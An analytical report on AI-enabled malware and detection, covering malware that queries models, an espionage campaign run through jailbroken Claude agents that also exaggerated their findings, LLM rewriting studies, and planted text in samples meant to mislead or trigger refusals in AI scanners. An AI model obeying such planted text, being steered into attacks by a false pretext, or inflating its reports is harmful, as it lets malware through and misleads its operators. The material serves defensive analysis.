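*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes the first AI-enabled malware that Google had found. One example, PROMPTFLUX, which Google identified in early June 2025, hides behind a decoy installer. Its author meant it to get new versions of its own code from Google's Gemini model so that old signatures would stop matching. One variant requested a complete rewrite every hour. But the author had disabled the self-updating function, and Google judged that PROMPTFLUX could not yet compromise a victim's device. Google shut down the accounts and other resources connected with it, and reported no victims.

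APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used PROMPTSTEAL, which Ukraine's computer emergency team calls LAMEHUG, against Ukraine. Google says this was the first time it had observed malware querying a language model in a live operation. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) credits the Ukrainian government with discovering the program in July, although Google says it identified the program in June.

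PROMPTSTEAL posed as an image generator. In the background, it prompted an open model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to write Windows commands that would collect information about the computer and copy documents from the user's folders. It ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers. Google gives no count of victims or stolen documents.

The model's contribution to PROMPTSTEAL was modest. A competent programmer could have written the commands it generated directly into the program, as in conventional malware. Leaving them out hid them from scanners, but the requests to the model were fixed text, which a signature can match unless the attacker disguises it, as attackers did in later samples.

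Blocking PROMPTSTEAL's connection to the model would have been awkward, because a program presented as an image generator has a believable reason to contact an AI service. Limiting its access to files would have worked better. It relied on ambient authority to copy the documents, so a sandbox that blocked access to the user's folders would have left it much less to steal.

Google could act against PROMPTFLUX because it controls access to Gemini, but an attacker who loses access to an open model on one site can run the same model elsewhere. Axios reports that Google's team is closely watching PROMPTSTEAL's use of an open model.

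QUIETVAULT, another program that Google saw in real attacks, uses AI tools that the victim has already installed. It steals software developers' login tokens, then has those tools search the computer for other secrets. The search could be hard to distinguish from normal work, since developers often let such tools read their files.

Malware that calls a model still seems to be a small category. In February 2026 Google described HONESTCUE, experimental malware that has Gemini write code to download further malware. PROMPTSPY has since done the same kind of thing on Android phones, calling a model while it runs. In May Google still called attackers' use of AI to disguise malware "often experimental". One likely reason so little malware calls a model is that attackers can use one on their own computers just as easily, and the malware then doesn't depend on a provider that could cut it off.

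### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

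The human operators chose the targets and persuaded Claude it was helping legitimate security companies test their defences. Teams of Claude agents then looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, the agents spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human spent two to ten minutes, mostly reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

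Claude also frequently exaggerated. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks at the time.

This is the best-known early case of an AI agent attacking real networks, but it involved little custom malware. The group relied overwhelmingly on free tools that professional security testers also use. A detector that scans files would often have had only these tools to check, and perhaps no file at all where the agents logged in with a stolen password.

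Anthropic monitors the use of its own model and eventually detected the campaign from its sustained activity. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts and notified the organisations affected. Such monitoring is a useful additional way to catch attacks, but it doesn't help against a group that runs an open model on its own machines. Anthropic also saw only the work that passed through Claude. It named no victims, so outsiders can't compare its estimates with the victims' own records.

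### What changed in the second half of 2026

More recent reports change the evidence considerably for AI agents, somewhat for AI-written malware, and hardly at all for malware that calls a model. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 reported attacks from 2025 in which attackers used AI or probably did, and 177 from 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out some of the attack in 13 of the 80 (16%) and 79 of the 177 (45%). The database counts published reports, so part of the increase may reflect greater interest. Only 57 of its 289 entries since 2023 were reported by two or more independent publishers.

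Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the most worrying case for detection. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware. When one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer recognised, then prepared it for use. The group's tools included a program for stealing passwords from browsers. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, and used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Some of its malware also blocked security updates on victims' computers, so new signatures wouldn't arrive.

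This attacker adapted to the products it faced, which standard product tests don't do. The case contradicts Unit 42's broad claim that AI doesn't help malware evade detection, at least for checks that an attacker can try out in advance. It is less clear that this method defeats behavioural detection on the victim's machine. Anthropic says that AI threatens defenders who rely on "static detections alone", and that attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around detections faster than defenders produce them. It doesn't report how long a rebuild took or how long the rebuilt malware went undetected. Security products also kept catching the malware, which is the only reason the agents had to rebuild it.

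Attackers are also looking for flaws in the detectors. In the same report, Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, whose AI-driven research into a major security product found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The group confirmed them in its own laboratory.

Other intruders got around the detector by not using malware. In September 2026, attackers on a US retailer's web server typed commands by hand, with spelling mistakes. Security software stopped every malicious program they brought in, and they tried one blocked program five times in about 20 minutes, according to Symantec's *How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* (2026).

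The next day the attackers sent around 50 long scripts with no typing errors. Some contained comments with reasoning about earlier results, and Symantec is highly confident that the attackers had AI help. About ten minutes after first querying the retailer's network-monitoring software, they used one of its components to run commands on a second server. Symantec thinks a person was probably copying results to a model and pasting back its answers. It saw the attackers steal login credentials, but saw no other data theft and no encryption. Symantec has investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May, most of them in September. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) reports that in June an intruder who had logged in with stolen credentials also used a one-off AI-written script to map a network.

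Some attacks now move faster than a human analyst can respond. Microsoft's *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider by attackers who used an AI platform called CyberStrikeAI. The attackers reached subscriber records within seven minutes, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP's Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026). Within 13 minutes they had planted web shells, small scripts for controlling a server through its website, on three more machines. Microsoft saw similar behaviour in seven other intrusions, including one at a national rail operator, but does not call the operation fully autonomous.

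*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports Google's claim that, in another attack, an AI system studied newly published software fixes, worked out what flaws they repaired and attacked systems without a human at any stage. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. The system left plenty of traces that a detector could have found, though perhaps not in time. *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that, in a separate case, an attacker broke into a company's cloud systems and then used AI agents to take thousands of login credentials in under six hours.

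The success rate of such attacks is unknown. Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents in November, and The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. But five cases are a small sample, and an attack that fails at the first step is less likely to be noticed.

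For the same reason, field reports are a poor guide to how well confinement works. Malware that starts in a tight sandbox, finds nothing to steal and stops may never lead to an investigation. But the internet provider's case shows one way confinement can fall short. The intruders queried the subscriber records with database credentials they had recovered from the provider's own web application. If the application needed those records to work, a sandbox would have had to allow the same access.

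## Does rewriting malware with AI defeat detectors?

Rewriting malware with AI often gets it past checks that compare its code with known malware, at least until an analyst studies some of the new variants and finds something they share. It does much less to hide what the program does when it runs. Most of the laboratory evidence comes from two experiments that seem at first to contradict each other. In one, most of the rewritten programs were recognised by fewer scanners than the originals were, while in the other a handful of simple rules still caught every variant.

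Malware authors already had two ways to vary their code. Polymorphic malware keeps the same code but wraps it differently in each copy, usually by encrypting it with a new key. Every copy has a new hash, but a scanner with an emulator can still unwrap the code and search it. Metamorphic malware rewrites its own code. For example, one program might add the numbers from 1 to 100 in a loop, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both get 5,050, but a scanner searching for the loop will miss the formula, and unwrapping the code doesn't help.

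Metamorphic malware used to require a skilled programmer to write a mutation engine, a set of rules for swapping pieces of code for equivalent ones. The copies could vary only in the ways those rules allowed. A language model can write the program from just a description of what it should do, and will usually write it a little differently each time.

### Two hundred versions of one program

Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, measured how different those versions are. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the same data-stealing program 200 times in Lua, a small scripting language. Three parts of the program found files of certain types, encrypted them and sent them to a server, and a main script ran those parts in order. A second copy of the model wrote tests for each of the three parts. An ordinary script then ran the whole program on dummy files in an isolated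 environment and checked that what reached a pretend server matched the originals byte for byte. All 200 variants therefore worked, so none of them differed merely because it was broken.

In all 200 runs, the prompts described what the program had to do. In 100 of them, the prompts also included a summary of earlier versions and an instruction to structure the code differently from them.

The researchers compared the variants in two ways. For structure, they turned each program into a tree, in which a loop, for example, is a branch that holds the instructions inside it. They then counted the smallest number of additions, deletions and relabellings that would turn one tree into the other:

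structural distance = number of edits ÷ number of nodes in the larger tree

If the larger tree has 200 nodes and the conversion takes 70 edits, the distance is 0.35. The semantic distance, which compares meaning, uses a separate model called UniXcoder to convert each piece of code into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Vectors for code that does similar things tend to point in similar directions, so the semantic distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Identical code scores 0 on both measures.

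| Part of the program | Structural, no request for variety | Structural, variety requested | Semantic, no request | Semantic, variety requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| Encrypting | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Sending | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Main script | 0.085 | 0.38 | 0.025 | 0.14 |

The model varied the first three parts quite a lot without being asked, and asking for variety raised the averages only slightly. But the averages don't show all of the change. Without the request, 89 of the 100 encryption parts belonged to one broad family of designs. With it, each of the 100 had its own design, and no two were closer than 0.26. The main script changed most, because the model had written almost the same one every time until the researchers asked for variety.

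Hortea and colleagues put the cost of a working variant at $0.41 without the request and $0.73 with it. Those figures include a discount for text repeated across prompts, and at list price they rise to $0.44 and $1.16. They also seem to omit the calls to the testing model, since the cost table lists exactly as many calls as the code-writing model made. Even at several times the price, a criminal who expects a ransom could afford a unique program for each victim. This would be less attractive for mass distribution. At $0.73 each, the 54,000 versions of Storm that appeared in one week of 2007 would have cost about $39,000, whereas wrapping old code in a new layer costs almost nothing.

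### What simple rules still caught

Security companies receive far too many files to study one at a time, so they group similar ones into families. Hortea and colleagues tried this with a standard method that looks for files with several close neighbours and sets the rest aside as noise. When the model had been asked for variety, the method set aside 88% to 93% of the variants for three of the four parts. An analyst relying on this grouping would have taken most of these variants for unrelated programs.

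The request for variety doesn't account for all of the attacker's apparent success. The file-finding parts were already 91% noise without it. For the sending parts, noise fell from 81% to 2% when the researchers asked for variety, because the model mostly used two ways of sending data. The method also set a separate definition of "close" for each part and each kind of prompt, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

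For three of the four parts, grouping by meaning put all 100 variants written with the request for variety into a single group. The researchers treat this as a problem for defenders, because a code-reading model can't tell the variants apart. But it could also help defenders recognise the variants as one family, provided that harmless Lua programs don't fall into the same group. The experiment didn't test this, because it included no harmless programs.

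The researchers then tried a much older method. They broke each program into its words and symbols and looked for short sequences that all the variants shared, ignoring any made up entirely of Lua's own vocabulary. For the sending part and the main script, one sequence caught all 100 variants, whether or not the researchers had asked for variety. With the longest sequences tested, the other parts needed at most two sequences when the researchers had asked for variety and three when they had not.

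These rules worked because the main script always loaded the other parts under the same file names, and the parts always called each other's functions in the same way. Hortea and colleagues describe the variety as "wide but shallow", and conclude that traditional static rules remain effective against modular malware written by a model.

The researchers' instructions fixed the file names and the way the parts had to fit together, so the model had little freedom to change them. The experiment therefore shows that a defender can exploit whatever an attacker leaves constant, but not that models are unable to vary it. The researchers warn that a program written in one piece would have no such joins between parts. They also chose the best rules after seeing all 100 variants, whereas an analyst who has caught only one has to guess which parts of it will recur.

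The study also tested only small scripts, mostly a few hundred lines or less per part. They were written in Lua, which runs from readable text, while most Windows malware is compiled. The researchers didn't measure how often their rules would flag harmless programs. They also deliberately left out behavioural detection, although every variant still had to search for files, encrypt them and send them away.

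### Rewriting malware that scanners already know

In *LLMalMorph*, Akil, Li and colleagues (2025) took the source code of ten existing Windows malware programs, including ransomware and password stealers. They had Codestral, an open model with 22 billion parameters, rewrite some of the functions in each. They used six styles of rewriting and produced 618 variants. A person spent 13.7 hours, or about 80 seconds per variant, fixing errors that stopped the code from compiling.

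The researchers then submitted the variants to VirusTotal and compared the share of scanners that flagged each one with the share that flagged the original. The share fell for 449 of the 618 variants, or just under 73%. To see whether these 449 still worked, the researchers ran them in an analysis sandbox and recorded their requests to Windows. A variant passed if it reproduced at least 96% of the original's requests in the same order, with extra requests allowed in between.

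| Program | Lines of code | Scanners flagging the original | Average for variants | Less-detected variants that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exeinfector | 230 | 72% | 41% | 75% |
| RansomWar | 1,377 | 66% | 50% | 56% |
| Fungus | 2,266 | 74% | 63% | 31% |
| Dexter | 2,661 | 83% | 72% | 67% |
| Babuk | 3,910 | 72% | 70% | 30% |
| HiddenVNC | 4,959 | 77% | 65% | 75% |
| Conti | 8,031 | 65% | 64% | 20% |

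The "over 66%" figure for working variants in the summary of *LLMalMorph* covers only the four programs that did best. Three of them are in the table, and the fourth, RedPetya, had the highest share at 86%. The simple average across all ten programs is about 52%. If that average held for the whole collection, somewhat more than a third of the 618 variants would have been less detected and still working.

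After rewriting, most scanners still flagged the average variant of HiddenVNC, a program for secretly controlling someone's computer. The chance that a randomly chosen scanner would miss it rose from about 24% to 35%. That is a real loss of protection, though VirusTotal mostly shows the results of scanning a file before it runs, so it understates what full products would stop. But an attacker can choose the least-detected variant, and only 29% of scanners flagged that variant of RansomWar.

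Rewriting barely changed the average detection of Conti and Babuk, two of the best-known ransomware families, and most of the variants that evaded more scanners no longer behaved like the originals. A 230-line virus was much easier to disguise. The models available in late 2026 are much stronger than Codestral and would probably break fewer programs, so the share of variants that still worked is likely to be the first figure here to go out of date.

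Rewriting had an inconsistent effect on machine-learning classifiers. Two of the three classifiers that Akil and colleagues tested detected none of the ten original programs at a strict false-alarm setting, so the rewritten variants had no detection to evade. The third detected four. The paper emphasises that one style of rewriting got 91% of the variants of one program, Babuk, past this third classifier. But the same style got no variants of two of the other programs past it, and no variants evaded it in 15 of the 24 combinations of program and style.

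It's also unclear how much of this needed a language model. The researchers also tested Malguise, an older kind of tool that patches finished programs without a language model. Its version of Fungus set off slightly fewer VirusTotal scanners than the average AI-written variant, while its versions of the other three programs set off two to six percentage points more. The comparison is rough, because Malguise made only one variant of each program and was aimed at a different target, but it doesn't suggest that AI rewriting was far better than the older method.

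The choice of model also affects whether a provider can monitor the attacker. Hortea and colleagues tested seven small models that run on an ordinary computer. Only the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced working code with any regularity, and it did so in 5.1% of attempts. They concluded that attackers still need a leading commercial model, but they tested nothing between that size and Claude. Codestral falls between the two, and Akil and colleagues ran it on a server with a single graphics card. A provider couldn't monitor an attacker who did the same.

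### Why the two results are compatible

The experiments measured detection at different moments. *LLMalMorph* tested whether existing rules and classifiers still recognised malware after it was rewritten. Hortea and colleagues tested whether a defender who already had the rewritten variants could find a rule that covered them all. A new rule can therefore catch variants that evaded the old ones.

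Suppose a company's scanner has a good rule for detecting a password stealer hidden in a free image editor. The criminals have a model rewrite the stealer and give a different variant to each person who downloads it, so the rule misses many of them. After a day or two, the vendor obtains several variants, and an analyst notices that they all prepare the stolen passwords for sending in the same unusual way. A new rule that detects this step catches the rest, including variants nobody has seen yet. But people who installed the editor in the meantime have already lost their passwords, and the criminals can now ask the model to change that step.

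Rewriting malware therefore mainly delays detection. The length of the delay depends on how quickly attackers can rewrite their malware and how quickly defenders can update their detectors, and neither experiment measured those speeds. AI has clearly reduced the effort for attackers. The Russian espionage group that Anthropic described in September had agents rewriting its malware automatically. The defenders' work includes getting a sample, finding what the variants share, and checking that the new rule doesn't flag innocent software. AI can help with the analysis, but it can't study a variant that nobody has submitted.

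### Detectors that use AI

A detector that analyses what code does should be harder to fool by rewriting than one that looks for particular bytes. Human experts can do this analysis by reverse engineering, or reconstructing a program's workings from the finished file, but it is slow and expensive. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes an attempt, announced in August 2025, to automate it.

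Project Ire starts by identifying the file's type and structure. It maps the routes that execution can take through the program, then analyses the important functions one at a time with a language model and tools such as decompilers, which turn machine code into readable code. It records the evidence for each finding so that a person can check it. Before giving a verdict, it can also compare the claims in its report with that evidence. In one of Microsoft's examples, this check flagged an unsupported claim that a function was meant to hinder analysis.

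Microsoft reports precision, the share of flagged files that were malicious, and recall, the share of malicious files that the system flagged.

| Test | Precision | Recall | Clean files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public collection of Windows drivers | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated tools could not classify | 0.89 | 0.26 | 4% |

The second test is more informative. Project Ire missed about three-quarters of the malware, but all of these files would otherwise have gone to human experts, so each correct verdict saved an expert a lot of work. Microsoft called the performance "moderate", which seems fair.

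The precision of 0.89 depends on how common malware was in the test. The three figures for the second test are consistent only if about 55% of the files were malicious. At the same error rates, the company in the earlier example, with 100 malicious files among 1,000,000, would get 26 true alarms and about 40,000 false ones. Project Ire, at least in that form, made sense as a second opinion on files that were already suspicious, but would have been useless as the first check on every file.

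Those numbers come from the models of mid-2025 and probably understate what a similar system could do now. A later Microsoft page, *Project Ire*, says the system will ship inside Defender as Binary Analyzer, but it repeats the driver results and has no newer ones. *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent* (2026) addresses the related problem of identifying an attacker's methods from the finished program. Neither of Microsoft's tests compared rewritten malware with its original, so it is plausible but not yet shown that such systems are hard to fool by rewriting.

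### Text that targets the AI analyst

Detectors that use language models have a weakness that older detectors didn't have. The model receives its instructions and the contents of the file it is analysing as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. An attacker can therefore put instructions for the model in the file, usually in a comment, where they don't affect how the program runs.

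In a survey by Cisco's Talos research team, the earliest malware with text meant to mislead AI analysis is FRUITSHELL, a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, describes a comment at the top that tells any AI reader the script only generates prime numbers, though it contains no code for doing so. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four different actors. The survey covers 84 samples from four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The most effective techniques swayed the analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs.

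That success rate is poor for an attacker who also has to get past other checks, but worrying for any company that relies on its model alone. The trick takes almost no effort to add, but the message has to be readable to the model, so a scanner can search for it. Fetterman argues that text inside a sample should be treated as evidence and never as an instruction.

Some attackers try to make the model refuse to analyse a file, rather than persuade it that the file is safe. ESET's *GuardBreaker*, published in September 2026, describes a script that a Russia-aligned group called UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. One of the script's comments asks for help with building a nuclear weapon. The group evidently hoped that this would trigger an AI scanner's safety rules and make it stop before it reached the part of the script that downloads malware. ESET presents this as an attempt, and the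 comment's presence doesn't prove that it worked. ESET also mentions a software package that repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window before it reached the malicious code.

A small test suggests that provoking a refusal can work. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, David Cohen (2026) gave several models a sample of the Shai-Hulud worm that opened with text meant to make them refuse. (He works for the security company JFrog and is not the Fred Cohen who proved that perfect virus detection is impossible.) Claude refused in every way he used it. Gemini refused when a program called it directly, but its chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen all read to the end and reported both the malware and the planted text.

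In the blocked cases, the model had often recognised the malware and was already describing the suspicious code when a separate safety filter cut off its answer. This was one sample, and companies adjust their filters often, so which models refused matters less than how the failure happened. A more capable model wouldn't fix the problem if the filter could still cut off its answer.

The damage depends on how the scanner handles a refusal. If it treats "no answer" as "nothing found", the malware gets through without the model having judged it safe. Cohen recommends treating a refusal as a missing result and sending the file on to static analysis, an analysis sandbox or a person. He would also count the planted text as a warning sign, since legitimate software has little reason to contain it. The worm in his test had several other suspicious features that a scanner could find without any model,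 including an install script in a package that was supposed to contain only type definitions.

This remedy is easy to apply and should work well against refusals, but it does nothing when the planted text leads the model to give a clean verdict, because there is no refusal to act on. Keeping other checks running regardless of the model's verdict addresses this. An analysis posted by Schneier (2026) in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* lists YARA rules and behavioural rules among the methods that such text does not affect. ESET's vice-president for AI, Juraj Janosik, says in Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* that some of these other layers may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models.

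ESET points out that attackers might also push files into human review to cause delays. A scanner can limit this by sending refused files to automated checks first and withholding them from users until those checks finish.

### Which layer AI weakens most

AI rewriting has weakened static rules the most. Hashes were already easy to evade, as Storm had shown in 2007. A well-chosen pattern used to last much longer, because it still matched after the malware was repacked, and only an attacker with unusual skill or patience would rewrite the underlying code. Now a model will do that for about a dollar, so rules are likely to stop working sooner and vendors will have to replace them more often. Static rules are still worth writing, as Hortea and colleagues' results show.

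The evidence on classifiers is too uneven for a confident ranking. A rewriting style that worked nearly every time on one program failed completely on another, and the classifiers were research systems that missed most of the malware even before it was rewritten. Commercial classifiers may do much better. Classifiers that use language models should handle rewritten code more easily, but attackers can interfere with them in a new way, by planting text.

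AI rewriting has probably weakened behavioural detection least. *LLMalMorph* incidentally supports this, because it counted a variant as working only if it made nearly all the same requests to Windows, in the same order, as the original. Those requests are much of what a behavioural detector watches, so variants that looked different and still worked would have given it almost the same evidence as the originals. This also fits Unit 42's field data, in which every FunkSec variant that ran on a protected computer raised an alert.

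Attackers can also use AI to change how malware behaves, and some are trying. According to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026), criminals had AI agents help develop and test malware against endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which monitor what programs do on a company's computers. Their tool had nearly 80 modules for trying more than 70 evasion techniques. The number of techniques tried is little evidence of how many worked, but it shows that criminals see behavioural detection as an obstacle worth a lot of effort.

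## How do phones limit what a malicious app can do?

Phones start every app with very little access and make it ask for more. A malicious app that gets nothing extra can't read other apps' data, so it usually has to persuade the user to grant access it shouldn't have. App stores and phones also scan apps for malware. Phones' security record is therefore evidence for combining confinement with detection, and only weak evidence about confinement alone.

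### A malicious torch app on Android

Suppose someone installs a free torch app on an Android phone. It turns on the light, but it also contains code for stealing contacts, photos, text messages and the passwords saved in the browser.

On a desktop computer, the torch would run with all of the user's ambient authority. Desktop systems had long kept different people's accounts apart but did little to separate one person's programs from each other. Google's *Android Security Paper* (2026) explains that Android's designers reused the mechanism that separates people's accounts to separate apps. Each app gets a private folder and its own user ID, the number the Linux kernel normally uses to tell people apart. When the torch tries to open the browser's password file, the kernel refuses because the file belongs to a different user ID.

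User IDs alone leave a gap, because an app can make its own files readable by everyone. If a banking app did this by mistake, a torch app could read its files. Android closes the gap with SELinux, which has the kernel enforce a central list of permitted actions, whatever a file's owner has chosen. This is called mandatory access control. Any action not on the list fails, which makes it a form of default deny. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, SELinux has separated apps from the system since Android 5.0. Since Android 9, it has also separated apps from each other if they were written for that version or later.

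The torch could also attack the kernel itself. Programs make requests to the kernel through system calls, and a flaw in the code that handles one of them might let the torch escape its sandbox. Since Android 8.0, a filter has limited which system calls apps may make, which puts some flaws out of reach. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) reports that 59% of the kernel flaws within reach of apps involved a single system call, which Android 6.0 restricted. Other calls have to stay open because apps couldn't work without them. Some exploit kits can break phone confinement, but the malware described below doesn't need one.

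The torch app needs a permission to access almost anything outside its own folder. Mayrhofer and colleagues, who helped build Android at Google, sort Android's permissions into five classes.

| Class | How an app gets the permission | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Install-time | Automatically, at installation | Internet access |
| Runtime | The user agrees to a prompt while using the app | Contacts, location, camera |
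| Special access | The user finds it in the phone's settings and turns it on | Installing other apps, reading notifications |
| Privileged | The manufacturer approves an app that comes with the phone | Carrier billing |
| Signature | The app carries the same developer's signature as the component that defines the permission | Configuring network connections |

Internet access is in the class of permissions that are easiest to get, so the torch app doesn't need anyone's approval to send out the data it obtains. A malicious app can also call an AI model over the network as freely as an honest one can.

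Contacts are harder to get. The first time the torch app requests them, the phone prompts the user, who can refuse and still use the light. Android 10 let users share the phone's location only while the app is in use. Android 11 extended this choice to the camera and microphone, and let users grant some permissions one time only.

A picker removes the need for a permission prompt. When an app needs one contact, a system window lists all the contacts and gives the app only the one the user picks. Android has similar pickers for photos and documents such as PDFs. Since Android 10, apps have lost direct access to the shared folders where the phone keeps its photos, so an app can't simply bypass the picker.

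What the torch can steal therefore depends mostly on what happens after installation.

| What has happened | What the torch can reach | What it still can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| The user has installed and opened it | Its own folder and the internet | Contacts, photos, messages, other apps' files |
| The user has picked one photo for it | That photo as well | All the other photos |
| The user has allowed access to contacts | The whole contact list, which it can upload | Messages, photos, saved passwords |
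| The user has allowed it to install apps | It can offer a second malicious app, which the user must approve | The second app starts with as little access as the torch did |
| It has exploited a flaw in the kernel | Potentially almost everything | Perhaps some encryption keys, which separate hardware protects |

A torch app that asks for access to contacts ought to look suspicious. A malicious messaging app could ask for the same access without seeming odd, because honest messaging apps have good reason to request it. If the user agrees, confinement still protects the browser's passwords, but the app can steal the contacts.

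### Do people understand what they are allowing?

Early Android relied much more on the user. Before installation, it listed all the permissions an app requested on one screen, and the user could accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), tested whether people read and understood this screen. They surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed another 25 in person, watching them install apps on their own phones.

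In both groups, about 17% of people looked at the permissions during an installation. In the coffee shop, 42% didn't know that the screen listed permissions. Only eight of 302 survey respondents (3%) correctly answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed. The marking was strict, requiring every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half of all answers included at least one correct option. But some misunderstandings were serious. Under the heading "Services that cost you money", almost as many people thought an app could charge their credit card as knew it could make phone calls.

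Felt and colleagues also asked the people in the coffee shop whether an app they used could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. One who got it wrong had some experience writing Android apps. To know that an app can't send messages, a user has to know that sending them requires a separate permission, one of 134 in Android 2.2, and that the app doesn't have it.

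Five of the 25 noticed permissions and understood them fairly well. The researchers suggested that such people might protect everyone else by writing critical reviews, but this seems unlikely to help when an app is only a few days old. In 2012, most people would have given a torch app access to their contacts if it asked. The sandbox correctly enforced the permissions users granted, but most users had barely considered them.

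Android 6.0 moved the permission request from installation to the moment when an app first needs the data. Mayrhofer and colleagues attribute the change to the realisation that users weren't equipped to decide at installation. A prompt for the microphone makes more sense when the user has just pressed a record button. Felt and colleagues had earlier advised against letting people grant permissions one by one until they understood them better, and pointed to studies in which people clicked through any warning that interrupted what they were doing.

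People still agree to most permission requests. In *Exploring Decision Making with Android's Runtime Permission Dialogs*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) followed 157 users of the newer prompts for six weeks and found that they granted 84% of requests. These users were not necessarily careless, because most requests presumably came from honest apps, and users could now refuse a request without giving up the app. The 84% figure does not measure how often people would refuse a malicious app's requests.

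Pickers are a better answer to the problem found by Felt and colleagues, who suggested building permission into things that users already do. When someone picks a photo to send, that choice gives the app access to the photo, so there is no technical question to misread. Mayrhofer and colleagues list pickers among Android's guiding principles, along with avoiding too many prompts, which people learn to ignore. But a picker doesn't suit an app that needs everything, such as one that backs up the whole address book.

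### Malware that asks for control of the screen

Some legitimate apps need to read and control other apps. A screen reader has to read out whatever is on a blind user's screen, and someone who can't use a touchscreen may need an app that presses buttons for them. Android allows this through accessibility services, which the user has to turn on. A malicious app with this access can wait until the user opens a banking app, then read the screen and press the buttons, without needing to open the banking app's files.

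Android can allow only apps with accessibility access to read the screen, but it can't ensure that they do so only to help the user, because a screen reader and spyware can perform the same actions.

PromptSpy, which ESET discovered in February 2026, works this way. ESET calls it the first known Android malware to use generative AI while running. It was disguised as a banking app called MorganArg, with an icon modelled on Chase Bank's, and seems to have targeted people in Argentina. The victim had to download an app from a website, allow it to install other apps, install a supposed update, and then turn on accessibility access for that update.

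After that, the operators could watch the screen, tap and type remotely. They could also capture the PIN that unlocks the phone. If the victim tried to uninstall PromptSpy, it covered the relevant buttons with invisible panels that intercepted the taps. To remove it, the victim had to restart the phone in safe mode, which disables apps that didn't come with the phone. PromptSpy didn't need a flaw in Android to do any of this, because the victim had granted all the access it used.

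AI played a small part in PromptSpy, which used Google's Gemini model to keep itself pinned in the list of recent apps so that neither the user nor the system would easily close it. Pinning an app works differently across manufacturers, so it is hard to write one fixed script for every phone. PromptSpy sent Gemini a description of the screen, followed its instructions about where to tap, and repeated this until the app was pinned. If Google had cut off PromptSpy's access to Gemini, the app would have become easier to close, but its remote control would still have worked.

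A person had to operate the remote control, which limits how many phones a gang can rob at once. A model that can find the right button on an unfamiliar phone could perhaps replace that person. ESET found no sign of this in PromptSpy, but it seems the more worrying use of the same ability, and it would need no permissions beyond those PromptSpy already requested.

Attackers may never have used PromptSpy to steal from anyone. ESET had not seen it on its customers' phones and thought it might be only a demonstration, although the website that distributed it suggests a real campaign. PromptSpy is better evidence of what the permission model allows than of how often such attacks succeed.

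Google has made accessibility access harder to obtain by fraud. According to the *Android Security Paper*, Android 16 blocks users from granting it to a newly downloaded app while they are on a call with a number that isn't in their contacts. This is aimed at scammers who talk victims through the settings. It wouldn't necessarily have stopped PromptSpy, which reached people through a website. Android 16's optional Advanced Protection mode would have stopped it, because it blocks all apps from outside the app store, including legitimate ones.

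### Why phones scan apps as well

A sandbox can't detect when an app gives a false reason for needing accessibility access. Google therefore checks apps before they appear in its store, Google Play, and runs a scanner called Play Protect on phones. Play Protect, which Google's *Android Security Explained* (2026) compares to an antivirus program, checks apps from any source and can disable or remove those it identifies as harmful. For example, it blocks the known versions of PromptSpy, which was never on Google Play.

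In its review of 2025, Google reported that Play Protect scans more than 350 billion apps a day, counting repeated scans of the same app on different phones. It also blocks apps downloaded through a browser or messaging app if they request permissions that fraudsters often abuse. That year it blocked 266 million attempts to install 872,000 different apps of this kind. Google doesn't say how many of those apps were legitimate.

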